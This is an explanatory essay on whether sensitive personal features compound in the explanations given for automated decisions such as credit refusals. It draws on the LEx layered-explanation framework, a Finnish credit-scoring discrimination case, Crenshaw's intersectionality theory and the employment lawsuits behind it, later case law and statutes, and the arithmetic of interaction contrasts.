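# Intersectionality and the Compounding of Feature Sensitivity in Automated Decisions

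## What is claimed when features are said to compound in sensitivity?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, such as whether they get a loan, a job or a benefit. People who are turned down often want a reason. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to supply reasons, and many of its methods point to facts about the person, such as income, age or number of credit cards. Some of those facts are unpleasant to hear. *LEx*, a short workshop paper by Singh, Cheong and colleagues (2021), proposed a way of deciding how much to tell people in such cases, and added in passing that sensitive facts may compound when they come together. It drew this idea from intersectionality, the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's thesis that people in several subordinated categories can face treatment that nobody sees by looking at one category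 at a time.

### A refused applicant

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a thinly populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, the company eventually said it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service. He had no payment defaults on record, and nobody had looked at his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the service scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, based on how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, so he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

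Each of those four items is a feature, a piece of information about a person that a model takes as input. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) gives the general form of such a decision. The lender holds a list of features x for each applicant. A model trained on earlier cases uses them to calculate an estimated probability p̂(y = 1 | x) of some outcome, here that the applicant will fail to pay. In the simplest case, the lender approves everyone whose estimate is at or below a threshold τ and refuses the rest.

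The law restricts different treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race or sex, which are called protected attributes. Nothing in that arithmetic distinguishes them from other features. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the man's case to a tribunal and asked it to consider gender, age, language "and their combined effect". In March 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination and backed its ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. Eight years later, FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* reported that some Finnish lenders had still never checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

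An explanation here is what the lender tells the applicant about the reasons for a decision. European lenders increasingly have to give one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and involve no meaningful human part, and *The explanation dialogues* (2025) lists an explanation and the chance to challenge the outcome among the safeguards for such decisions. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) records that the Finnish data protection authority found that the company's online credit service made decisions of this kind and ordered it to explain the system's logic to a complainant. A newer consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), goes further. Its text, which Lawplayer reproduces, gives consumers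 the right to request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of any credit assessment that uses automated processing of their data.

### The layers of explanation

Singh and colleagues wrote LEx ("layers of explanation") as a position paper and ran no experiment for it. They start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy norms depend on the setting, and they want designers to think about explanations the same way. A designer should ask who receives the explanation, why that person needs it, and how to give it. When a loan is refused, for example, the applicant needs the explanation to learn how to get approval next time.

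Two quantities, stakes and sensitivity, guide the "how". Stakes are the good or bad consequences of the decision for the person, including its effect on their freedom to act. Singh and colleagues grade stakes low, medium or high. Opening a social media account has low stakes, and a business loan that could secure or ruin someone's finances has high stakes. Sensitivity is how strongly a person is likely to react emotionally to an explanation or to a feature in it, and is graded only low or high. News that an event has sold out has low sensitivity, while a reference to someone's ethnic background can have high sensitivity, particularly for a member of a minority.

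Stakes and sensitivity vary separately, so there are six combinations, and the paper has an example for each. A shop's recommendations based on a customer's demographics have low stakes and higher sensitivity. An automatically graded exam and a job application decided on a protected attribute both have medium stakes, but only the job application is sensitive. At high stakes, refusing a small trader a loan under a business rule is less sensitive than denying an accused person bail because of a statistical link to a protected attribute. The sensitivity of a lending decision therefore depends on which feature the lender cites.

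The form of the explanation runs through four levels, which Singh and colleagues illustrate with a loan refused over income:

| Level | What the lender tells the applicant | The credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no explanation | The decision alone | "Your loan has been denied" |
| Layer 1: feature-based | The features relevant to the decision | The decision rested on income, with a stated weight |
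| Layer 2: contrastive | Also, how those features would have to differ | An income above a stated figure might bring approval |
| Layer 3: directive | Also, what to do about it | Get a second job or ask for a promotion |

Researchers have other names for some of these explanations. A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit or blame, as the weights in Layer 1 do. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, as Layer 2 does. A directive explanation is a counterfactual explanation with instructions attached.

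Each layer contains the one below it, so Singh and colleagues add the rule that if one layer is inappropriate, every higher layer is too. The designer then has to find the highest acceptable layer. In the credit example they stop at Layer 2. A lender can legitimately consider income, but advice to earn more can insult, and people who played loan officers for Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, called it "condescending". The applicant can still ask for Layer 3. An employee locked out of an account after more than ten login attempts can receive all three layers at once, ending with the advice to reset the counter or wait 48 hours.

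The rule assumes, perhaps wrongly, that extra information never softens what came before it. An applicant might read a bare list with income at the top as a verdict on their worth, and adding a target figure might make it hurt less. Singh and colleagues do not consider this possibility or say which layer goes with which of the six combinations of stakes and sensitivity. Their two worked examples differ in both stakes and sensitivity, so a designer cannot tell from them how much the stakes matter on their own.

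The case of the man in Finland is a harder test than income. The company first gave him roughly the baseline. Under Layer 1, he would have learned that his residence, gender, age and mother tongue had counted. Under Layer 2, he would have learned that a woman or a Swedish speaker who otherwise matched him would have got the credit. Layer 3 has no sensible content here, since nobody can act on advice to have had a different mother tongue. If Layer 1 is already too hurtful, the rule leaves only the bare refusal, and the new directive does not let a lender stop there once the applicant asks for more.

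### What the passage on Crenshaw asserts

Singh and colleagues discuss Crenshaw in two sentences. They write that her framework "may also be relevant", since features "interact or overlap with each other". They add that combinations of features "may directly shape one's circumstance" and that combining features "plays a key role in compounding the sensitivity of sets of feature(s)".

The claim that combinations of features shape a person's circumstances needs different evidence from the claim that they compound sensitivity. The first is about what happens to people. In the Finnish case, given the rest of the applicant's profile, the lender refused him credit because he was both a man and a Finnish speaker, and neither alone would have been enough. An investigator can establish this from the lender's scoring method without asking anyone how they feel. The second claim is about how people react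 to an explanation of the decision. Someone might lose a loan because of a combination and not be bothered by the explanation, while someone else might find it hurtful to see two facts together even though the model used only one of them.

Crenshaw wrote about how discrimination law handled Black women, which bears on the claim about circumstances. Extending this to sensitivity requires a further premise, roughly that people whose lives have been shaped by a combination of features will hear a mention of that combination as a reference to everything that has come with it. This seems plausible, but Singh and colleagues do not state it, and they offer no test or formula for compounding.

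The paper's next illustration, that ethnicity may be a less sensitive subject for someone from the dominant culture than for others, does not help much because it involves only one feature. It shows that sensitivity depends on who is listening. That could still count as a kind of compounding if compounding is judged by the features a person has, regardless of which ones the lender mentions. An immigrant might react more strongly than a native-born applicant to the same remark about low pay, even if the lender never mentions origin. Compounding could also mean that the lender mentions both origin and pay, and the pair hurts more than the two remarks would separately. The phrase "sets of feature(s)" fits this second sense, which is also the one a designer of explanations can act on.

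### Three senses of "sensitive"

In LEx, "sensitivity" means emotional sensitivity. Lawyers and privacy researchers use the word for other things, and mixing up these senses causes a good deal of confusion.

Information is sensitive in the legal sense because the law singles it out, and different laws single out different things. Sargeant and Magnusson list nine characteristics that the UK's Equality Act protects, including race, sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The GDPR's "special categories" of data include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, as well as union membership, which the Equality Act does not protect. They do not include age or sex.

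Income is on neither list. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine an algorithm that rejects a loan applicant for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair, they say, but it would be lawful in the UK because spending habits, income and even poverty are not protected. Lawmakers expect lenders to look at income: the European Parliament's summary of the new directive includes it among the things a credit check should be based on. So a lender may use the feature that drew the complaint of condescension, and in the EU is supposed to. Singh and colleagues say more generally that a sensitive feature may be legal and still inappropriate.

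The privacy sense concerns who else can learn a piece of information. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) describes an employee of the Italian post office who applied for a loan through a staff portal. She complained that, when the bank refused her, it entered her net income and existing commitments on a platform that her colleagues could read. The regulator's finding was narrower. It fined both companies over their privacy notices and, as Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) notes, did not find that any decision had been automated. Still, her complaint shows what is distinctive about this sense, because she already knew her own income and objected to her colleagues being able to see it.

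In *Putting Privacy into Perspective*, Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues measured how far the legal and privacy senses diverge. They asked 601 German internet users to rate 40 types of data from 1, "not sensitive at all", to 6, "very sensitive". Passwords and financial account numbers received the highest average ratings, above 5.5, though the GDPR gives account numbers no special protection. Religion and political affiliation, which it does specially protect, averaged "rather not sensitive". We can learn little about emotion from either result. For example, few applicants would be hurt to see their own account number in a letter from the bank.

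Average ratings can also hide differences between groups. Schomakers and colleagues suggest that religion scores low because most respondents belong to a faith that nobody discriminates against, and the minority for whom it is dangerous to disclose barely affects the mean. They did not test this, but it matches Singh and colleagues' point that ethnicity can be sensitive for one group and not for another. Sensitivity also depends on the setting. Garner (2016), in *Sensitivity of Personal Data Items in Different Online Contexts*, surveyed 1,200 people in the UK and found that they seldom rated data as sensitive when a service needed it to work. By the same logic, an applicant might readily give a payslip to a lender but mind very much if a colleague saw it.

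Sensitivity in the emotional sense also matters in practice. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) found that stronger emotional reactions to explanations were associated with poorer understanding of them. The reactions may have impaired understanding, or poor understanding may have caused the reactions. But if emotional reactions do impair understanding, a lender that gives an applicant a true but painful explanation may fail even to inform them.

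### The claim as a hypothesis

Stated so that someone could test it, the claim is this: a person's reaction to an explanation that mentions features A and B together exceeds the sum of the reactions to A alone and to B alone. "Reaction" has to mean what the feature adds to the hurt of the refusal itself, or the sum would count the bad news twice. Write R₀ for the reaction to a refusal that mentions neither feature, R_A and R_B for the reactions when the lender mentions one of them, and R_AB for the reaction when it mentions both. The hypothesis is then

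R_AB − R₀ > (R_A − R₀) + (R_B − R₀).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate their hurt from 0 to 10. A bare refusal letter scores 2, one that mentions mother tongue scores 3, and one that mentions gender scores 4. Mother tongue adds 1 and gender adds 2, so if the effects are additive, a letter that mentions both should score 5. If it scores 7, the extra 2 points are an interaction, and the features compound because together they hurt more than the sum of their separate effects. A score of 4 would mean that mother tongue adds nothing when gender is already mentioned.

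People also say "compound" when they mean only that two painful facts hurt more than one, an unsurprising claim that a score of 5 would satisfy. If effects add up, a lender writing the letters can rate its features one at a time and total the ratings. If they compound, two features that are harmless individually may be harmful together.

The LEx scale is too coarse to show whether features compound in sensitivity. It has only "low" and "high", so a feature already rated high cannot be rated higher. Two low features that become high together might have compounded, or they might just have added up to enough to cross the line. A test needs a finer measure and four versions of the same refusal letter, with neither feature, each one alone, and both. The loan amount and layer must stay the same, and a bland feature such as the loan term should fill the gaps so that every letter mentions the same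 number of features. The test also needs readers to whom the features actually apply. Singh and colleagues do not say which sets of features compound or for whom, but the tester has to name the pair of features and the group of people beforehand, because anyone who tries enough pairs on enough groups will find an excess somewhere by chance.

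## What did Crenshaw argue about overlapping categories?

Singh and colleagues took the idea of compounding from a theory about lawsuits. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds including race and sex, and in the 1970s and 1980s Black women brought cases that involved both. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined three of these cases. She argued that the judges used a "single-axis framework", which treats discrimination as happening along one category at a time. Such a judge pictures sex discrimination as what happens to white women and race discrimination as what happens to Black men, so the law protects Black women only to the extent that their experience resembles one or the other.

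### The lawsuits

General Motors kept women off the assembly line at its St. Louis car plant until May 1970, citing Missouri laws that limited women to nine hours of work a day. Some women made seats and upholstery in the cushion room, but none of them was Black. Before 1970, the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, according to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. After a recession began, the company laid off about a quarter of its 8,561 workers in January 1974. The union contract required it to lay off the most recent hires first, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

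Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority rule perpetuated the company's earlier exclusion of Black women. The trial judge wrote that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He worried that recognising combinations would open Pandora's box by creating a new protected class for every permutation. The sex claim failed, in part because General Motors had hired women before Title VII took effect, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The trial judge thought the race claim belonged with another race suit against the company, and he dismissed it when the judge in that suit refused to take it.

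The plaintiffs' loss had less to do with combining race and sex than the case's fame suggests. Crenshaw discusses only the trial ruling. The Eighth Circuit did not "subscribe entirely" to the trial judge's reasoning, and it upheld his decision on the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had just ruled that ordinary seniority systems are lawful even when they prolong discrimination from before the Act. A judge who fully accepted Black women as a protected group would still have had to reject the seniority claim. The trial ruling is better evidence of how the judge reasoned than of why the plaintiffs lost. He compared Black women with women in general and saw no problem because he did not ask which women the company had hired.

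Tommie Moore worked for Hughes Helicopters in California and sued over promotions to the top craft grades and to supervisor. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc.* (1983), the 435 people in the top grades in June 1979 included 339 white men, 35 Black men, 6 white women and no Black women. Moore wanted to represent women and Black employees generally, but the courts let her represent only Black women. She had complained to the federal employment commission as a Black woman and never simply as a woman, so the trial court doubted that she would look after white women's interests. It also doubted that she believed Black men had suffered discrimination. Crenshaw objected that a white woman who alleges discrimination "against females" need not mention her race, though she may be no better placed to speak for every woman.

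After this ruling, Moore could no longer use as evidence the fact that women held 8 of the 435 jobs in the top grades. She had to prove her case from the figures on Black women alone, and these depended heavily on whom the court counted as a possible candidate. Black women made up 4.9% of the bargaining unit on average, which would predict about 21 of the 435 jobs. But the court considered only qualified Black women. It cited a figure for Los Angeles, where Black women held 0.2% of comparable jobs, which would predict fewer than one. For supervisors, it noted that two more promotions would have brought Black women up to their expected number, and it would not infer discrimination from so small a gap. The narrow class made Moore's sample too small to prove much either way, but it was not her only difficulty, because the demand for qualified candidates would probably have shrunk the numbers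 for women as a whole too.

In Payne v. Travenol, Black men were the ones excluded. Travenol made intravenous solutions in Cleveland, Mississippi, and its production staff was all white until the mid-1960s. It then hired Black workers at lower rates than white workers. Until 1968 it also asked the state employment service to send only men for the better-paid job of material handler and only women for the job of assembler. Willie Mae Payne and two others sued in 1972, and the class at first included all Black employees and applicants. After the only male plaintiff withdrew for religious reasons, Payne added a claim of sex discrimination, and the trial court removed Black men from the class. The court then found that Travenol had discriminated by race and gave Black women a remedy that excluded Black men.

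The Fifth Circuit affirmed this in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc* (1982). It reasoned that the women meant to prove that Travenol favoured men in assigning the better job, so Black men could not trust them to represent their interests. Crenshaw calls such conflicts "presumed", which is a little unfair here, because the Fifth Circuit warned judges not to "lightly reject" a Black woman's claim to represent all Black people and all women, and told them to look for an actual conflict. It thought it had found one in the job assignments. It also said that courts usually split the class into subclasses, which was impossible once no man remained to lead one. Still, the trial court had found race discrimination at the plant and left out half of the people it affected.

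Crenshaw saw that her complaints seemed to contradict each other. In the General Motors case, the judge treated Black women as no different from white women. In the other two cases, judges treated them as too different to represent anyone else. She answered that both complaints can be true because Black women can experience discrimination in more than one way.

### The intersection, the basement and the sum

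Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident may be caused by one car or by several coming from different directions. In the same way, a Black woman's injury may come from race discrimination, from sex discrimination or from both. Crenshaw added that it can be hard to reconstruct an accident from the skid marks, and that when nobody can tell which driver did the harm, people tend to hold none of them responsible. She likened a court that insists on a single cause to someone who calls an ambulance only after identifying the driver.

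Her other image is a basement that holds everyone disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexual preference, age or physical ability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have every disadvantage at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, their heads against the ceiling. The people in the room above open a hatch for anyone who can say that, "but for" the ceiling, they would be upstairs too. Only those at the top of the stack can crawl through.

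Crenshaw's basement analogy fits some cases much better than others. If an employer hires neither women nor Black people, a Black woman fails the "but for" test on both grounds, because he would still have rejected her if she had been white or if she had been a man. If a harm falls only on a combination, as in the Finnish credit refusal, the applicant passes the test on both grounds, because changing either gender or language would have reversed the decision. A judge can therefore use the test to detect a purely combined harm by changing one attribute and holding the other fixed, which the General Motors judge did not do.

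Crenshaw also wrote that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Most talk of compounding comes from this sentence, which is more sweeping than the rest of her essay. Nine pages later she lists the ways Black women can experience discrimination, and only some of them exceed that sum. The three lawsuits include an example of each.

| How the harm reaches a Black woman | Example | Does it compound? |
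|---|---|---|
| In the way it reaches white women | General Motors kept all women off the assembly line | No, sex explains it |
| In the way it reaches Black men | Travenol hired no Black production workers before the mid-1960s | No, race explains it |
| By race and by sex at once | Travenol hired Black applicants at lower rates and put women in the worse-paid job | Not necessarily, since the two harms may just add up |
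| As a Black woman specifically | General Motors employed white women and Black men, but no Black women in production before 1970 | It can |

The last row can arise without anybody singling out Black women. Suppose General Motors had one rule against women on the assembly line and another against Black workers in the cushion room. With only the first rule, a Black woman could still work in the cushion room. With only the second, she could still work on the line. Measured in jobs lost, each rule alone has no effect on her, but together they leave her without a job. The effects compound even though each rule mentions only one category.

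The absence of Black women from a payroll does not prove that their disadvantages compounded. Being a woman might eliminate most of an applicant's chances and being Black might eliminate the rest, so the two effects could leave her with no chance just by adding up. The trial judge was wrong to overlook Black women as a group, whether their disadvantages compounded or merely added up.

"Greater than the sum" could therefore mean that the harm is larger than addition predicts, or that adding harms together misses something about the kind of harm involved. The context favours the second reading. Crenshaw goes on to refer to the "particular manner" in which society subordinates Black women, and argues from this that feminists cannot simply add Black women to theories built on white women's lives. She doesn't measure the size of the harm, and her argument doesn't require it. Singh and colleagues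 need the first reading. Her essay gives them a reason to look for a harm larger than the sum, but it is not evidence that one exists.

### Structures, politics and images

In 1989 Crenshaw focused mostly on courts. In *Mapping the Margins* (1991), she turned to violence against women of colour and classed the ways race and gender intersect as structural, political or representational.

Structural intersectionality is the way a person's position in society changes what happens to her. Crenshaw visited women's shelters in Los Angeles and looked at the US marriage fraud rules. Someone who immigrated to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay "properly" married for two years before applying for permanent status, and then both spouses had to apply. Many women stayed with violent husbands for fear of deportation. In 1990 Congress added a waiver for victims of domestic violence, who could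 support their claims with reports from police, doctors, psychologists, schools or social services. A woman who spoke little English, shared a house with her husband's family and had no private telephone could rarely collect this evidence. Some shelters turned women away because nobody there spoke their language.

Crenshaw writes that intersectional subordination need not be intentional and often results from one burden that "interacts with preexisting vulnerabilities". Congress meant the two-year rule to stop sham marriages. The rule was a nuisance for a happily married immigrant, and a violent husband was a danger to a citizen who could leave, but for an immigrant woman with a violent husband, each problem made the other much harder to escape. This is the clearest case of compounding in either essay, and it has the same form as the two factory rules.

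Political intersectionality concerns women of colour as members of two groups that often have different political goals. Crenshaw asked the Los Angeles police for domestic violence figures by precinct, which would have given a rough breakdown by race, and they refused. An official told her that domestic violence activists feared opponents would dismiss the issue as a minority problem, and that representatives of minority communities feared the figures would feed stereotypes of violent Black and Latino men. Both worries were reasonable, but they led the police to withhold information that abused women of colour needed. Crenshaw also found that most crime statistics broke victims down by sex or by race, and none by both.

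Representational intersectionality is about how a culture portrays women of colour. Crenshaw's main example was the obscenity prosecution of the rap group 2 Live Crew. She objected both to prosecutors singling out Black performers and to defenders who excused the lyrics' degradation of Black women as a form of Black humour. Of the three forms, this one is nearest to Singh and colleagues' concern. A refusal letter that puts someone's origin next to their low income may remind them of a stereotype that neither fact would bring to mind alone. This extends Crenshaw's idea, since she was writing about popular culture.

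In a footnote, Crenshaw cites median yearly incomes of $12,609 for Black men, $9,812 for white women and $7,875 for Black women. Black women had the lowest income of the four groups once white men are included, but that doesn't show that their disadvantages compounded. Measured against white men's median, Black women's shortfall would exceed the sum of the shortfalls for Black men and white women only if white men's median was below $14,546. It was well above that, so in dollars Black women's shortfall was smaller than the other two added together.

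### Multiple jeopardy and the matrix of domination

Crenshaw cites several Black feminist writers who had been working on the same problem. Frances Beale had described Black women's position as "double jeopardy" in 1970. In 1988 the sociologist Deborah King objected that people took such phrases to mean that racism and sexism, and perhaps class, could be added together. She proposed "multiple jeopardy" instead and suggested that the relationship was closer to multiplication. She also held that which factor matters most depends on the time, the place and the part of life in question.

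King's claim that the effects of racism and sexism multiply sounds stronger than Crenshaw's claim, but it is not necessarily stronger as arithmetic. If racism and sexism each halve someone's chances, multiplying the effects leaves a quarter of those chances, while subtracting half twice leaves none. On a more modest reading, King was denying that the factors work independently, not offering a formula.

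The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins shifted attention from the person to the system. In *Black Feminist Thought*, first published in 1990, she used "matrix of domination" for the overall way a society organises its oppressions. The 2000 edition divides it into four domains: institutions such as law and the labour market, the bureaucratic routines that manage people, the ideas that justify the arrangement, and everyday dealings between individuals. A credit-scoring system would belong mainly to the bureaucratic routines. Collins also stressed that few people are purely victims or purely oppressors. A white woman, for example, may be disadvantaged by her sex and advantaged by her race in the same job interview.

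### Where subdivision stops, and what it divides

The trial judge's remark about Pandora's box is a version of the objection that philosophers and social theorists have raised most forcefully. If Black women need separate attention, so do Black lesbians, and then poor Black lesbians, and the division seems to stop only at individuals, about whom no general theory is possible. Judges worried about this too. In Judge v. Marsh (1986), a federal trial court in Washington accepted claims that combined race and sex but allowed only one extra characteristic, for fear of creating a "many-headed Hydra".

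Crenshaw points out in a footnote that a white man who sues for reverse discrimination is also making a claim that combines race and sex. If a judge made him separate the two, he could not prove race discrimination, since white women are unaffected, or sex discrimination, since Black men are unaffected. Yet she found no case in which a court turned a white man away on this ground, and judges noticed the combination only when the plaintiff was a Black woman. The law also limits how many combinations can support a claim, because it protects a short list of characteristics and a plaintiff has to show that the combination made a difference. In 2020, Katherine Gasdaglis and Alex Madva offered a more general answer to the problem of how many subgroups to consider. They treat intersectionality as a guide for checking whether one category changes how another works, so no complete list of subgroups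 is necessary.

These replies answer the objection of principle better than the practical one. Each further division leaves fewer people to compare, and Moore's case shows how quickly there can be too few to provide enough evidence.

In 2005 the sociologist Leslie McCall described three ways in which researchers handle categories. Anticategorical researchers distrust the categories and try to show that labels such as "woman" or "Black" oversimplify people's lives. Intracategorical researchers study a neglected group at one intersection in detail, as Crenshaw does with Black women. Intercategorical researchers provisionally accept the usual categories and compare all the groups they create, as McCall did with wage inequality across American regions. Only the intercategorical approach can test whether a harm exceeds the sum of the separate effects of race and sex, because calculating that sum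 requires data on all four groups. A close study of Black women may reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure, but it cannot show by itself that the harm is more than additive.

Critics also disagree about whether the theory concerns identities or structures of power. Jennifer Nash asked in 2008 whether everyone has an intersectional identity or only people with several disadvantages. Crenshaw had already denied offering a "totalizing theory of identity", and most of her 1991 examples are about institutions. In a 2013 article with Sumi Cho and McCall, she again tied the theory to how power works.

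The refused applicant in Finland was a man and a Finnish speaker in a country where most people speak Finnish, so neither attribute puts him in a subordinated group. If intersectionality is about any combination of attributes that a decision depends on, his case is a textbook example. If it is about overlapping systems of power, his case is unlawful discrimination with a similar structure but without the history that concerned Crenshaw. This history matters for sensitivity because the argument that a combination hurts more due to past treatment works well for people who have long been treated badly for that combination, but gives little reason to expect the same reaction from him.

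### What courts and legislatures have done with combined claims

Some American judges accepted claims that combined race and sex discrimination before Crenshaw wrote. In Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980), a federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it does not discriminate against Black men or white women. The court drew on Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not refuse to hire mothers of preschool children while hiring fathers of preschool children. Lawyers call this "sex-plus" discrimination, and in Jefferies the "plus" was race. Crenshaw objected that even the courts that protected Black women seemed to think their claims raised problems that "standard" sex discrimination claims did not.

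In Lam v. University of Hawai'i (1994), Maivan Clech Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent, had applied to direct a law school's programme in Pacific Asian legal studies. The trial judge rejected part of her discrimination claim because the people hiring had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share. A judge therefore cannot clear an employer by considering race and sex discrimination separately.

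The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view in Parris v Trinity College Dublin (C-443/15, 2016). David Parris's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when he was 64. A younger gay colleague could still qualify, and a heterosexual colleague of his own age could have married in time. Only gay employees above a certain age had never had the chance. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that a combination of grounds cannot amount to discrimination where neither ground does so separately. Yet Parris lost the pension for his partner in much the same way as the imagined worker lost both the assembly line and the cushion room.

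Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would avoid this result, but it has never been in force. It would let someone claim for less favourable treatment because of a combination of two protected characteristics, without having to show discrimination on each one separately. It covers seven of the Act's nine characteristics, which makes 21 possible pairs. It does not cover combinations of three, or neutral rules that disadvantage one group more than others. The government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force, to spare businesses the cost. In April 2025, a later government asked for evidence on how to strengthen protection against combined discrimination.

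California addressed the problem in SB 1137, which has applied since January 2025. The statute amended the state's civil rights, education and employment laws to cover any combination of protected characteristics, and the legislature endorsed the reasoning in Lam. Federal policy in 2025 was less helpful to plaintiffs like Moore. Her claim rested on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. In April, the president ordered agencies to give such cases less priority, though workers can still bring them privately.

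The EU has since written the idea into legislation, at least for pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to implement by 7 June 2026, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, age or disability. It lets courts take such discrimination into account when they set compensation, but it does not require employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A woman who suspects that her employer underpays migrant women can allege this in court, but she will usually have to find the figures herself.

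## When is a combined effect more than the sum of its parts?

Even with the pay figures, that woman would need a way to tell whether the effects of being a woman and being a migrant compound at her employer or only add up. The usual tool is the interaction contrast, which compares the average outcomes of four groups: people with neither attribute, only the first, only the second, and both.

Call the attributes A and B, and code each as 1 if a person has it and 0 if not. P(1,0) is then the loan approval rate among people who have A but not B. The contrast is

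P(1,1) − P(1,0) − P(0,1) + P(0,0).

P(1,1) − P(0,1) is how much A changes the approval rate for people who have B, and P(1,0) − P(0,0) is how much it changes the rate for people who don't. The contrast is the first change minus the second. If A lowers the approval rate by 20 percentage points whether or not people have B, the contrast is zero and the effects are additive. This is the same comparison as for hurtful refusal letters, with approval rates in place of ratings. Because approval is a good outcome, compounding makes the contrast negative here, but it makes the contrast positive when the figures measure refusals or hurt.

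### Four kinds of discrimination

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, use the contrast to separate four kinds of discrimination. In single-axis discrimination only one attribute matters. In multiple discrimination both matter and their effects add up. In intersectional discrimination neither matters separately but the combination does. Compounded discrimination has both separate effects and an interaction. Some invented approval rates show the differences:

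| Kind | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| Multiple | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Intersectional | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| Compounded | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% | −20 |

The imagined worker who lost both the assembly line and the cushion room belongs in the intersectional row, as does David Parris, Kanubala and Valera's own example. Their "compounded" label covers both harm beyond the sum and interactions that leave people with both attributes better off than the sum predicts.

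Their formulas don't quite match their examples. They measure the separate effect of gender as the average gap between women and men of all races. In the intersectional row, if the four groups are the same size, the lender approves 60% of people with A and 80% of people without it. That 20-point gap comes entirely from people who have both attributes, but the formulas would count it as an effect of A and reclassify the case as compounded. Measuring each separate effect against people who have neither attribute, as the table does, is better.

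The choice matters with real data too. In 1999 Kevin Schulman and colleagues published an experiment in which doctors watched recorded interviews with actors playing patients with chest pain, and decided whom to refer for cardiac catheterization, an examination of the heart. On average the doctors referred women less often than men and Black patients less often than white patients. But they referred white men, white women and Black men at the same rate, 90.6%, and Black women at 78.8%. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* cites the experiment as evidence that researchers cannot add the average effect of being a woman to the average effect of being racialised. Doing so here would wrongly imply that the doctors referred white women and Black men less often than white men.

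### One set of rates, several answers

The effects in the table's second row add up only if they are measured as differences. Suppose again that a lender approves 80% of people with neither attribute, 60% of people with either one and 40% of people with both. An analyst could instead say that each attribute multiplies the approval rate by 0.75, or that it multiplies the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by 0.375, from 4 to 1.5. Each way of measuring gives a different prediction for people with both attributes.

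| Measure | Calculation | Predicted approval rate | How the actual 40% compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 80 − 20 − 20 | 40% | As predicted |
| Ratio of approval rates | 80 × 0.75 × 0.75 | 45% | Worse |
| Odds of approval | 4 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.5625 | 36% | Better |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 20 × 2 × 2 = 80% refused | 20% | Better |

With ratios, the conclusion can even depend on which outcome the analyst counts. Here the group does worse than predicted when counting approvals but better than predicted when counting refusals. With differences or odds, the conclusion is the same either way.

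VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore tells readers little more than that both factors matter. In their main example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of 1.5% for people with both, which is far too low, and multiplying them predicts 5.8%, which is somewhat too high.

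Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whom to help with limited resources should use differences, because they measure how many people would benefit. In the lung cancer figures, if removing asbestos undid the extra risk, removing it from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cases, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers. Ratios would wrongly favor non-smokers, because asbestos multiplies their risk about sixfold and smokers' risk less than fivefold. Likewise, a regulator who wants to know where discrimination prevents the most people from getting loans should use differences.

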